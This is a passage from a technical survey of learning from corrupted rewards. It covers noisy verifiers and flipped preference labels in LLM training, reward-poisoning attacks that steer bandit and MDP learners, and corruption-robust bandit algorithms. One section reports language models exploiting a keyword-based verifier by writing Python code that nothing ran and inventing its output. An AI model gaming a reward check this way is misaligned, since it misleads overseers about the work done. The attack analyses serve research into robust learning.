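Other results contradict it. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J was still 0.4. By contrast, purely random rewards (J = 0) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Some researchers think GRPO's limit on the size of each update amplifies habits the model already has, while others think the model had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open, but they note that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards, so the effect depends on the model.

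Error rates are also not constant. In one study, a verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At the higher rate, J is negative if the verifier also rejects more than 17% of correct answers.

### Randomly flipped preference labels

Preference labels have the same kind of threshold. If each label flips with probability ε, then FP and FN are both ε, so J = 1 − 2ε. When people prefer answer a with probability P, the labels favor it with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)P. For P = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, a majority of labels still favor a, with probability 0.56.

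A learner that knows ε can remove the distortion. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show how to do so for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO assigns each label the loss

L = −log σ(βh),

where h is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and β is a positive constant. Let L′ be the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

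[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. Suppose ε = 0.2, and the loss is 0.30 for the clean label and 1.35 for its reverse. If the label is not flipped, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 1.35)/0.6 = −0.05. If it is flipped, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 1.35 − 0.2 × 0.30)/0.6 = 1.70. The average is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.30, the loss on the clean label.

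The price is a noisier estimate. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/N),

where N is the number of labels and d the number of parameters. The bound also has κ, the smallest slope of the link function, in the denominator. It requires log-probabilities that depend linearly on d known features of the answers (up to normalisation), and a dataset that covers all of these features. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 25 at ε = 0.4 and 2,500 at ε = 0.49.

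At ε = 0.5 the correction divides by zero, and no other method would do better. Every label is a fair coin toss whichever answer people prefer, so the two-world argument applies. Above 0.5, a learner that knew ε could reverse all the labels, but one that assumed ε was 0.4 when it was 0.6 would learn the opposite of what people want.

In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons of which they flipped 40% at random. DPO with clean labels scored 0.99. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 after 1,000 steps and the corrected version scored 0.99. A popular alternative, which softens the labels without removing the bias, scored 0.83. The researchers knew the flip rate, ε, because they had set it, but on real data they treat it as a setting to tune. The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely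 to be flipped, which an adversary who selects particular comparisons would violate.

### Errors that the learner can trigger

Some errors fall between random noise and deliberate attack because nobody planned them, but they depend on what the learner does. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small language models, whose accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% with a correct verifier. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final result.

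The outcome was different when the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". In the second case, the models began to write Python code that nothing executed, and then made up its output. This code replaced the arithmetic, which had stayed mostly intact when the models opened with "Certainly!"

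If 5% of wrong answers initially contain the word and the verifier makes no other mistakes, J starts at 0.95. Each update makes the word more common, until every answer contains it, the verifier accepts everything, and J is 0. The threshold still applies at each moment, but an error rate measured before training is a poor predictor of J's final value.

A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start can even lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues tested verifiers that accepted answers close to the correct one, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided verifier initially accepted fewer wrong answers but led to lower accuracy, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

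False negatives did less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, J started near zero, but one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. A learner has a reason to avoid false negatives, which lower its reward, and to seek out false positives, which raise it.

### Corrupting the readings that count

An adversary can also choose to corrupt the rewards that matter most to the learner's decisions. Suppose a platform shows two ads 10,000 times each, then uses whichever drew more clicks for the rest of a million views. With click rates of 5% and 3%, the ads draw about 500 and 300 clicks in the trial. An adversary who suppresses 250 of the better ad's trial clicks makes it look like the worse one. The platform then shows the wrong ad for the remaining 980,000 views and loses about 19,600 clicks. If 250 clicks had disappeared at random over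 the whole run, only two or three would have come from the better ad's trial.

Good bandit algorithms never completely stop trying an action, but they very rarely try ones that look bad. If a learner's regret on every clean problem with two actions is at most of order (log T)/Δ, the learner can play the worse action only about (log T)/Δ² times. With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 rounds. An adversary who makes the best action look worse for that short a period can keep the learner away from it for a long time. Lykouris and colleagues use this to prove that regret can grow like a power of T under corruption, compared with log T on clean data. Algorithms that keep retesting rejected actions can recover from early corruption, but their regret on clean data is higher.

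### What it costs to steer a learner

Early corruption is one case of a more general result. Suppose a strong adversary wants the learner to settle on a target action. It leaves the reward alone when the learner chooses the target and lowers the reward when the learner chooses anything else. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove that the learner's regret guarantee bounds the total corruption this takes. The proof has three steps.

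1. For the learner, the altered rewards are simply another bandit problem, one in which the target is the best action. Its regret in that problem is at most R, because the guarantee covers every problem.
2. If the target's reward is always at least ρ above the minimum, every other choice costs the learner at least ρ in the altered problem. It can therefore make at most R/ρ other choices.
3. The adversary spends budget only on those choices, and at most 1 on each. The total corruption is at most R/ρ.

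For two actions and a million rounds, R is about 1,400. With ρ = 0.3, the adversary alters at most about 4,700 rewards, or 0.47% of them. If the target's clean reward is 0.3 and the other action's is 0.5, the learner's clean regret is 0.2 × 995,300, or about 199,000. Random errors at the rates FP = 0.3 and FN = 0.2 would falsify between 200,000 and 300,000 rewards without changing which action looks best.

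The theorem does not depend on the details of the learner's algorithm. It implies that the lower a learner's regret, the less corruption an adversary needs to steer it. For learners with logarithmic regret, the corruption needed is only logarithmic in T. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, credit this observation to Jun and colleagues (2018) and show that it still holds when the adversary has to estimate the actions' mean rewards during the attack.

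The attack still works without the assumption about ρ, but at a higher cost. If the target's reward is sometimes at the minimum, the adversary must occasionally raise it as well. Against a learner with regret of order √T, the cost then rises to order T^(3/4), about 32,000 in a million rounds. Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that does not rely on knowledge of the learner's algorithm has a cost of at least this order.

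The adversary must see the action before corrupting the reward. A weak adversary, which cannot do this, would need to lower the other action's reward from 0.5 to 0 in every round, which takes a budget of 500,000 instead of 4,700. Liu and Shroff use this difference to explain why they found learners so vulnerable while Lykouris and colleagues, who assumed a weak adversary, could construct a robust learner.

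The same reasoning works for decisions over several steps. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider an adversary who wants the learner to follow a target policy and alters rewards only on steps that depart from it. The total change to the rewards is at most the largest single change times the number of departures, and a learner with sublinear regret departs only a sublinear number of times. Each change must exceed what the learner would gain from the departure by a margin that is larger for states the learner rarely visits. Rewards in their model can be any size, so the adversary can always make a large enough change to enforce any target policy.

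### Problems that resist steering

Real problems often restrict which false rewards a learner could infer. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has d known features, and the rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on them. An adversary who lowers the apparent reward of one action also changes the learner's estimates for every action with similar features, possibly including the target.

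Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, determine when this protects the learner. They call a problem attackable for a given target policy if an adversary can make any learner with sublinear regret follow that policy in all but a sublinear number of episodes, at a sublinear total cost. Whether it can depends on an optimisation problem. Choose new linear rewards for each step so as to make a margin m as large as possible, under three conditions:

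- In every state that the target policy reaches, the target action's total future reward exceeds that of every other action by at least m.
- The new rewards equal the clean ones wherever the learner follows the target policy.
- The coefficients that define the new rewards stay within a fixed size limit.

The problem is convex, so standard software can find the largest m when there are finitely many states and actions. The theorem is that the MDP is attackable exactly when this m is positive.

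One direction repeats the argument about regret. With a positive margin m, the target policy is the best one under the new rewards, every departure from it lowers the learner's expected reward, and the adversary needs to corrupt rewards only when the learner departs. For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues analyse LSVI-UCB, an ordinary algorithm with no defences, which fits a linear estimate of future reward and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If an adversary could steer it with little corruption, the estimates it had formed after many visits would satisfy the three conditions with m at or above zero. This is impossible when the largest possible m is negative, so no such attack exists in that case. They treat m = 0 separately, and rule out an attack there only for false rewards that also fit the linear form.

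A one-step example shows where the resistance comes from. A doctor can prescribe a low, medium or high dose, with clean rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the learner knows that the reward is a linear function of the dose. An adversary wants the learner to settle on the medium dose. On any straight line, the medium dose's reward is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Its best possible margin over the other doses is 0, when the line is flat, so the attack fails. The paper also describes a two-step MDP with a margin of −0.1, which Rangi and colleagues had shown in 2022 to resist attack.

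This protection holds for only one target at a time, and the same adversary could steer the learner to the low dose. Rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the low, medium and high doses would lie on a straight line, leave the low dose's reward unchanged and give a margin of 0.1. The patient would then be worse off than with the medium dose. The protection also depends on how the learner represents the problem. If the learner treated the three doses as unrelated actions, the adversary could steer it to any of them.

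Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the criterion on three simulated control tasks: making a two-legged robot run forwards, a car climb a hill, and a pendulum balance upright. The adversary wanted the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill, and the pendulum to stay at a right angle. None of these tasks is linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that make them approximately linear. Different training runs gave different features, some with a positive margin and some without, and the researchers collected 100 of each kind per task.

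Judged by the learner's final behavior, the attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases with a positive margin and in 7% to 12% of cases without one, which the criterion classes as resistant. The criterion is therefore a good predictor even where its assumptions hold only approximately. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add that resistance in the linear approximation does not guarantee resistance in the original task.

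### How the attacks fit with robust regret bounds

These results are compatible with algorithms whose regret is only of order √T + C, which are different learners from the one steered above. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 4,700, such a bound comes to about 5,700, while the steered learner lost 199,000. Steering a learner takes at most R/ρ corruption, so a learner can withstand a strong adversary with budget C only if its regret guarantee on clean data is not too small compared with C.

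Bogunovic and colleagues make this precise by proving that a budget of 2R can force linear regret. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) proves the same for a learner searching for an unknown value that varies smoothly with the context. An algorithm that keeps its regret sublinear at budget C must therefore have a clean regret of more than C/2 on some problems.

Algorithms that take C as an input make this trade. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) gives one with regret of order d√T + dC for rewards that depend linearly on d features, and shows that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 2,000, the bound is about 30,000. The algorithm may lose that much even if no corruption occurs. By the theorem of Ma and Zhou, an attack on a learner with this guarantee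 could require total corruption of 30,000/ρ, far more than the 2,000 available to the adversary.

If a learner does not know the corruption budget C and has regret of order √T on clean data, a strong adversary can force linear regret with a budget of order √T. In a regret bound of the form √T + aC, the factor a must therefore be at least of order √T. Against a weak adversary, a can be a constant.

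Even the best of these bounds permits serious harm once C is well above the clean regret. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 100,000, a bound of √T + C allows a regret of about 101,000. If the gap between the best action and the runner-up is 0.1, a learner that chose the runner-up in every round would have a regret of 100,000 and still satisfy the bound.

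## Choosing among a few actions under a corruption budget

A bandit with a few unrelated actions is the simplest setting in which a learner can withstand a weak adversary without knowing the corruption budget C. The learner does this by randomising, which keeps most of the corruption out of the observations it relies on.

### Arm elimination and wider intervals

Active arm elimination is a standard algorithm for clean data. It plays the actions in turn and averages each one's observed rewards. After n plays, the average is very likely to be within about √((log T)/n) of the true mean, and the range this far above and below the average is the action's confidence interval. When one action's interval lies entirely above another's, the algorithm drops the lower action for good. An action with gap Δ(a) lasts for about (log T)/Δ(a)² plays, because by then the intervals are as narrow as the gap.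 Each play costs Δ(a), so the total regret is of order

Σ (log T)/Δ(a), summed over the worse actions.

The algorithm never restores an action it has dropped. An adversary who falsifies the rewards from about log T plays at the start can therefore get the best action permanently dropped, and regret then grows linearly in T.

Lykouris and colleagues (2018) start with a fix for a learner that knows C. Corruption totaling C can shift an average over n plays by at most C/n, so they widen each confidence interval by C/n. The best action is then kept with high probability. Eliminating a worse action takes about (log T)/Δ(a)² + C/Δ(a) plays, and the extra C/Δ(a) plays add regret of order C for each worse action. The fix works even against a strong adversary, because the C/n bound holds whichever plays the adversary corrupts.

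The drawback is that the wider intervals increase the learner's losses even when no corruption occurs. On clean data, with two ads whose click rates differ by 0.1 and C = 1,000, the learner shows the worse ad about 10,100 times and loses about 1,010 clicks. Without the wider intervals, it would lose about 10.

### Parallel layers

To avoid this problem, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of arm elimination. In each round, the slow copy chooses the action with probability 1/C, and otherwise the fast copy does. Each copy learns only from the rounds in which it chose. The adversary must commit to its corruption before the draw, so on average only 1/C of the corruption reaches the slow copy, which is at most one unit. With 99% probability, the slow copy receives no more than about 7.6 units, however large C is, and slightly wider confidence intervals can account for that.

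If C is unknown, the same idea works with about log₂ T copies, called layers. Each round has up to four steps.

1. Draw a layer at random. Layer 2 has probability 1/4, layer 3 has 1/8, and layer ℓ has 2^(−ℓ). Layer 1 gets all the remaining probability.
2. Play the action that this layer has tried least, among those it has not dropped, and update this layer's averages only.
3. If the layer's intervals now show that an action is worse than another, drop it from this layer and from every faster one.
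4. If the layer drawn in step 1 has no actions left, play any action that remains in the fastest layer that still has some.

Eliminations pass only from slower layers to faster ones. An adversary may cause the learner to drop the best ad from layer 1 almost at once, but the learner keeps testing that ad in the slower layers. When the results in a slower layer show that the only ad left in layer 1 is worse, the learner removes it from both layers. Layer 1 is then empty, so the learner chooses from the ads that remain in the slower layers.

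With C = 1,000 and two ads with a gap of 0.1, layer 10 runs in about one round in 1,000 and receives about one unit of corruption, so its conclusions are reliable. It needs about 100 plays of each ad, which takes about 200,000 rounds. Until then, the faster layers may show the wrong ad nearly every time, losing 0.1 × 200,000 = 20,000 clicks.

The general bound on average regret has the same form:

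regret ≤ order of log(KT) · Σ (KC + log T)/Δ(a).

The factor K appears because a slow layer divides its few rounds among K actions, while a fast layer may play the same bad action every time. C multiplies 1/Δ(a), so each unit of corruption does more harm when the gap is small. Lykouris and colleagues also show that C in the term for action a can be the larger of the total alterations to a and the total alterations to the best action, so tampering with a third ad does not affect that term.

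A strong adversary could defeat this design because it can often infer the layer from the action. If the fast layers have dropped an ad and the ad appears anyway, a slow layer must have chosen it, and the adversary can use its corruption budget on that round.

### Giving bad actions another chance

Gupta and colleagues removed the factor 1/Δ(a) from the corruption term with an algorithm that never drops an action. It divides the run into epochs and uses each epoch's data only to plan the next. It starts with an estimated gap D(a) = 1 for every action, and epoch m goes as follows.

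1. Plan n(a) = λ/D(a)² plays of each action, where λ depends on log K and log log T. The epoch's length N is the sum of these plans.
2. In every round of the epoch, draw action a with probability n(a)/N.
3. At the end, divide the total observed reward from a by n(a) to get an estimate r(a).
4. Take the highest value of r(a) − D(a)/16 as a cautious estimate of the best mean.
5. Set the new D(a) to this value minus r(a), or to 2^(−m) if that is larger.

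Here is the fifth epoch for three ads, with plays in units of λ.

| Ad | Old estimated gap | Planned plays | r(a) | New estimated gap | Plays planned for epoch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 256 | 0.60 | 0.031 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.42 | 0.176 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.516 | 4 |

The apparent best ad's share of plays rises from 90% to 97%, but the other two ads still get some. If an adversary had corrupted ad 3's results in an earlier epoch, these plays would reveal the mistake.

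Corruption adds only a limited amount of regret because the probabilities stay fixed throughout an epoch. An action with planned plays n(a) receives about n(a)/N of the epoch's corruption, spread over n(a) plays. Its estimate therefore moves by roughly the epoch's corruption divided by N, however rarely the learner plays it. To hide a gap of Δ, the adversary must spend about ΔN. A wrongly favored action then gets at most 4N plays in the next epoch, which costs 4ΔN, a fixed multiple of what the adversary spent. Any error that carries over into later epochs shrinks by a factor of eight each time. Since up to K − 1 actions can benefit at once, the full bound is of order

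KC + Σ (log T)/Δ(a),

with a further factor for the terms hidden in λ.

The constants in the proof are large. For three ads, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, λ is about 11,000, so the first epoch takes about 33,000 rounds. The theorem shows how regret grows, but its bound is a poor estimate of regret in short runs.

Gupta and colleagues give an example in which their algorithm's regret actually reaches about KC. One action always has reward 1 and the others always have reward 0. After a few uncorrupted epochs, the learner plays the good action almost all the time. The adversary then sets that action's observed reward to 0 for one whole epoch of about C rounds. All K actions now look equally good, so the next epoch is about K times as long as it would have been and includes on the order of C plays of each bad action. For K = 10 and C = 1,000, the regret is about 9,000.

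In the worst case over all gaps, the clean part of the bound becomes √(KT). With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, this is about 3,200, and the corruption term is 10C. The corruption term is the larger of the two once C exceeds about 320, which an adversary can reach by altering 0.03% of the rounds by one unit each. Every gap in this worst case is about 0.003, and the layered algorithm's guarantee is much weaker there. With one unit of corruption, its bound is about 32,000, ten times what a learner would lose by choosing a worse action in every round.

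### Starting from algorithms for adversarial rewards

The other route starts from algorithms that require no assumptions about how rewards are generated. Their observed regret is of order √(KT) even if an adversary sets every reward, but older versions did no better on ordinary random rewards. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) gave a "best of both worlds" algorithm, Tsallis-INF, which achieves the best possible order in both cases without being told which case applies.

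Tsallis-INF works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus a reward. After each round, it divides the observed loss by the probability of the action it played and adds the result to that action's total L(a). In round t, it plays action a with probability

p(a) = 4 / [η(L(a) − x)]²,

where η shrinks like 1/√t and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. On clean data, a worse action's total exceeds the best action's by about Δ(a)t, so p(a) is of order 1/(Δ(a)²t). Summed over T rounds, this gives about (log T)/Δ(a)² plays, the same order as arm elimination.

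The proof bounds the observed regret R from both sides. Write S for Σ (log T)/Δ(a).

1. For any rewards at all, R is at most b·Σ √(p(a)/t), apart from smaller terms. The sum covers all rounds and all actions except the best, and b is a constant.
2. R is also at least Σ Δ(a)p(a) − 2C. The learner loses Δ(a) on average whenever it plays a, and corruption can hide at most 2C of the total loss.
3. Take any θ between 0 and 1. Since R minus its lower bound is never negative, adding θ times this difference to R cannot make it smaller. With the upper bound from step 1, each round and action then contributes at most 2b√(p(a)/t) − θΔ(a)p(a), which cannot exceed b²/(θΔ(a)t) for any p(a).
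4. Adding up gives R ≤ b²S/θ + 2θC, apart from smaller terms. If C is below S, θ = 1 gives a bound of order S. If C is above S, θ = √(S/C) gives one of order √(CS).

The result is

observed regret ≤ order of S + √(CS).

For ten actions with gaps of 0.1 and C = 10,000, S is about 90 and the corruption term is about 950, ignoring the logarithm in S. Converting to clean regret adds a term of order C, as it does with expert advice. Ito proved a lower bound of order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ) for observed regret, using an adversary that narrows the gaps between actions. This makes √C growth the best possible on average, up to a factor of log T.

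Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, replaced the logarithm in the corruption term with one that shrinks as C grows, until the bound matches the √(KT) guarantee. In the same example with a million rounds, the logarithm falls from about 13.8 to 2.3, which reduces the corruption term by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants.

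Both analyses assume a single best action before corruption. Zimmert and Seldin suspected that only their proof needed this assumption, since having several best actions did no harm in their experiments, and Ito cites later work that removes it. The bound above is also weak when an adversary alters a fixed share of the observations but never shrinks a gap by more than half, because C then grows with T even though the best action can still be identified. An older algorithm by Seldin and Slivkins handles this case. Zimmert and Seldin left open whether Tsallis-INF does too, having found an error in their earlier proof that it does.

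### Why regret must grow linearly with C

In the example of two swapped actions from Gupta and colleagues, if the adversary makes its random swaps only in the first 2C rounds, the corruption and the clean regret are each about C, even for a learner that knows C.

Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound on observed regret. If an algorithm's average regret on clean problems with two actions is at most of order (log T)/Δ, then on some corrupted problem its observed regret is at least of order C, with a probability that does not shrink as T grows.

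1. In the clean world, action 1 has mean ½ − Δ and action 2 has mean ½. Because its regret is low, the learner plays action 1 at most about (log T)/Δ² times on average.
2. Divide a long stretch of the run into blocks, each ending at three times the round where it began. There are about log T blocks, so in at least one of them the learner plays action 1 only a constant number of times on average. Say this block runs from round C to round 3C.
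3. In the corrupted world, action 1 is really the better one, with mean ½ + Δ. For the first C rounds, the adversary lowers its observed mean to ½ − Δ. The two worlds look the same until round C.
4. After round C, only plays of action 1 can reveal the difference. The learner makes so few of them that, with some fixed probability, they turn out as they would in the clean world, and it continues to neglect action 1 until round 3C.
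5. In the first C rounds, action 2 has the higher observed rewards, so the learner may gain up to about 1.1ΔC over action 1. In the next 2C rounds, it loses at least 1.9ΔC, less a constant. Later rounds can win back only about log T.

For Δ = 0.1 and C = 10,000, the learner gains at most about 1,100 and then loses about 1,900, so its net regret is roughly 800. The fixed probability can be very small. At Δ = 1/6, the proof's lower bound on this probability halves with each additional play of action 1 that the proof must allow for.

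This theorem is compatible with the √C bound for Tsallis-INF because Zimmert and Seldin bound the average regret over runs, while Lykouris and colleagues show that some runs still have high regret. In other runs, the learner detects the change soon after round C and keeps its early gains, and the resulting negative regret offsets the bad runs in the average. More frequent retesting does not help much, since Lykouris and colleagues prove nearly the same result for algorithms whose clean regret grows like any power of log T with exponent below 2.

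### Current bounds

The gap between KC and C in Gupta and colleagues' analysis prompted several improvements. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, close it by fixing the length of every epoch in advance, at about K·4^(m−1) rounds times a logarithmic factor. The rounds left over after the planned plays go to the action that looked best in the previous epoch. In the earlier example, the adversary could ruin a short epoch and make the next one K times as long. With fixed lengths, the epoch it must ruin is already K times as long, so the attack costs K times as much. The average regret is of order

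C + Σ (log² T)/Δ(a),

plus a term that does not grow with T. The algorithm needs neither C nor T as an input.

Hu and Chen say this answers the open question of Gupta and colleagues. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, Liu, Wang and Fang (2025) credit a 2021 algorithm by Xu and Li with a bound of the same order.

Liu and colleagues study a simpler method called SAMBA, which stores only one probability per action. When an action other than the current favorite earns a reward, SAMBA shifts probability to it from the favorite. When the favorite earns a reward, the other actions' probabilities fall. The effect of an alteration of size c disappears after a number of rounds proportional to c, and the regret is of order (K log T)/Δ + C/Δ. They call this asymptotically optimal. That is true for a fixed gap, but the corruption term is 1/Δ times the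 lower bound. The step size must be below Δ/(μ* − Δ), which is 0.2 when the best mean μ* is 0.6 and the gap Δ is 0.1, so the learner needs some idea of the gap.

The table compares the corruption terms for clean regret, with K = 10 and every gap equal to 0.1.

| Algorithm | Corruption term | C = 10 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, layers | KC · Σ 1/Δ(a) | 9,000 | 900,000 |
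| Gupta and colleagues | KC | 100 | 10,000 |
| Zimmert and Seldin, converted to clean regret | C | 10 | 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | C/Δ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Hu and Chen | C | 10 | 1,000 |

Over a million rounds, a learner that always chose a worse action would lose 100,000, so the layered algorithm's bound of 900,000 guarantees nothing.

Tsallis-INF has the same corruption term as Hu and Chen's algorithm, and its clean term is smaller by a factor of log T. Hu and Chen, like Liu and colleagues, object that it has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, though Zimmert and Seldin report that a few steps of Newton's method are enough. Hu and Chen add that such methods are hard to extend to learners that update only occasionally or work in groups. Their own algorithm has a version for M batches of rounds, with a corruption term of C·T^(1/(M+3)). For a million rounds, this is 10C with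 three batches and about 3.2C with nine. If V learners pool their observations, the corruption term for each is C/V. When the group has no central coordinator, the algorithm in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) keeps each learner's corruption term proportional to C.

Corruption is harder to handle when the learner must also respect limits that it has to discover, such as a maximum rate of complaints about ads. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) let the losses change arbitrarily. They define C by measuring how far the limits' average values in each round are from a fixed set of values, then adding up these distances over all rounds. They compare the learner with the best fixed mix of actions that respects the limits over the whole run. They also add up the learner's violations, and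 rounds under a limit don't offset rounds over it. If C is proportional to the number of rounds T, an impossibility result from 2009 implies that no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation.

If the learner sees every action's losses and violations after each round, regret and total violation are both of order √T + C. If it sees only the chosen action's, Stradi and colleagues' algorithm tries all actions equally for about T^β rounds before it starts to optimise. For β of at least ½, regret is then of order T^β + C·T^(1−β) and violation of order T^β + C. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 100, β = ½ gives a regret of about 101,000 and a violation of about 1,100. Raising β to ⅔ lowers the regret to about 20,000 but raises the violation to about 10,100.

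## Linear rewards: weighting observations and coping with an unknown budget

The bounds for unrelated actions grow with K, because a click on one ad reveals nothing about another. A platform with a million ads needs a model that connects them. In a linear bandit, each action has d known features x₁, …, x_d, and its mean clean reward is

θ·x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

The coefficients θ are the same for every action and unknown to the learner. In a linear contextual bandit, the available actions and their features change from round to round, for example because the features also describe the visitor. Regret then compares the learner's choice with the best action available in that round. On clean data, the best possible regret is of order d√T, even with infinitely many actions. A bandit with K unrelated actions is the special case in which each action has its own feature, so d = K.

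Because ads share coefficients, a false click on one ad also changes the estimates for all ads with similar features. The learner can no longer limit the effect of corruption by gradually dropping bad actions. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that elimination makes no sense when every round brings a new set of actions.

### How one observation can move the estimate

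OFUL, a standard algorithm for this problem, estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty λ on large coefficients. It keeps a matrix V that starts as λ times the identity and gains a term xxᵀ for every action played. The uncertainty of an action with features x is

u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

which is small in directions the learner has observed often. OFUL plays the action with the highest θ̂·x + βu(x), where θ̂ is the estimate of θ. This is the highest reward that still seems plausible, and β sets the width of the plausible range.

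Suppose there are two features and λ = 1, and the learner has played (1, 0) about 100,000 times and (0, 1) never. An adversary who changes the next reward by 1 moves the estimate of θ₁ by about 0.00001 if the learner plays (1, 0), and the estimate of θ₂ by 0.5 if the learner plays (0, 1).

For unrelated actions, a learner that knows C can protect itself by widening its confidence intervals. Wei and colleagues use an example with a single feature to show that this is not enough for linear rewards. The learner chooses between x = 1 and x = −1 for 100 rounds, and between 0.01 and −0.01 after that. The true coefficient is 1, so the positive option is always better, but the adversary reverses the sign of the first 100 rewards. In least squares, an observation at x = 0.01 has only 0.0001 times the weight of one at x = 1, so it takes a million correct observations to outweigh the 100 false ones.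 The learner therefore picks the wrong sign for a million rounds and incurs regret of about 20,200. Widening the confidence interval does not help, because it extends equally on both sides of the wrong estimate. In general, examples of this kind force regret of order √(CT).

### Uncertainty weighting

In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, He, Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by giving each observation the weight

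w = min(1, α/u(x)), with α of order √d/C.

The term u(x) is the uncertainty just before the observation arrives, and both the regression and the matrix V use the weights. Here is the two-feature example again, with C = 100, so α ≈ 0.014.

| | Direction (1, 0) | Direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.003 | 1 |
| Weight of the next observation | 1 | 0.014 |
| Effect of changing its reward by 1, without weights | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
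| Effect with weights | 0.00001 | 0.014 |

If the adversary spends its whole budget on the first 100 observations of (0, 1), the estimate of θ₂ is wrong by 0.99 without weights and by 0.66 with them. The weights have a larger effect on the uncertainty, which falls to 0.10 without them but only to 0.59 with them. The error is therefore ten times the uncertainty without weights, but only 1.1 times with them. With weights, the learner is still uncertain enough to keep testing that direction.

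The regret bound follows in five steps.

1. Measure errors in units of uncertainty. Random noise shifts the estimated reward of any action x by at most about √d · u(x).
2. A change of size c to one reward adds at most |c| · w · u to this multiple of √d, where w and u belong to the corrupted observation. The weight keeps w · u at or below α, and later observations can only reduce u. All corruption together therefore adds at most αC.
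3. Set β to about √d + αC. The true reward of every action then lies within its plausible range, and since the learner plays the action with the highest plausible reward, it loses at most 2βu in a round.
4. Add up the uncertainties. Each observation reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, and there are only d directions, so the sum of wu² over the run is at most of order d. In rounds with weight 1, the values of u then add up to at most about √(dT). In the other rounds u = wu²/α, which adds up to at most about d/α.
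5. The regret is at most of order (√d + αC)(√(dT) + d/α). With α = √d/C, this equals 2(d√T + dC).

A much larger α would make C multiply √T in the bound, and a much smaller one would discard useful data. For d = 2, C = 100 and a million rounds, the bound is about 4,400 with the right α and about 144,000 with α = 1.

In Wei and colleagues' example, the 100 reversed rewards amount to C = 200, so α = 0.005. The false observations get a combined weight of about 0.56 instead of 100. Correct observations outweigh them after about 8,300 further rounds, and the total regret is about 370 instead of 20,200.

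Earlier algorithms had either worse bounds or narrower uses. The robust elimination method of Bogunovic and colleagues has a corruption term of d^(3/2)·C and needs a fixed, finite set of actions. The method of Wei and colleagues handles changing action sets with regret of order d^4.5·√T + d⁴C against a weak adversary, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Uncertainty weighting needs only ordinary regression and works against a strong adversary. If every suboptimal action is worse than the best available one by at least Δ, the regret of uncertainty weighting is also at most of order d²/Δ + dC. Later work applies the same weights to pairwise comparisons.

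### Why a strong adversary can cause regret of order dC

Bogunovic and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid regret of order dC against a strong adversary, even if the learner knows C. A simple example with ten unrelated actions (d = 10) shows why. One action, chosen at random, always has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. An adversary with a budget of 2,000 reports 0 whenever the learner plays the good action.

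All ten actions look identical until the learner has played the good one 2,000 times. In the first 10,000 rounds, the learner can play at most five actions 2,000 times each. With probability at least one half, the good action is not among those five, and in that case the learner has lost at least 8,000. In general, this loss is at least dC/2 − C.

With the same budget, a weak adversary could hide the good action for only 2,000 rounds, because it has to falsify that action's reward in every round.

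### The gap between weak and strong adversaries

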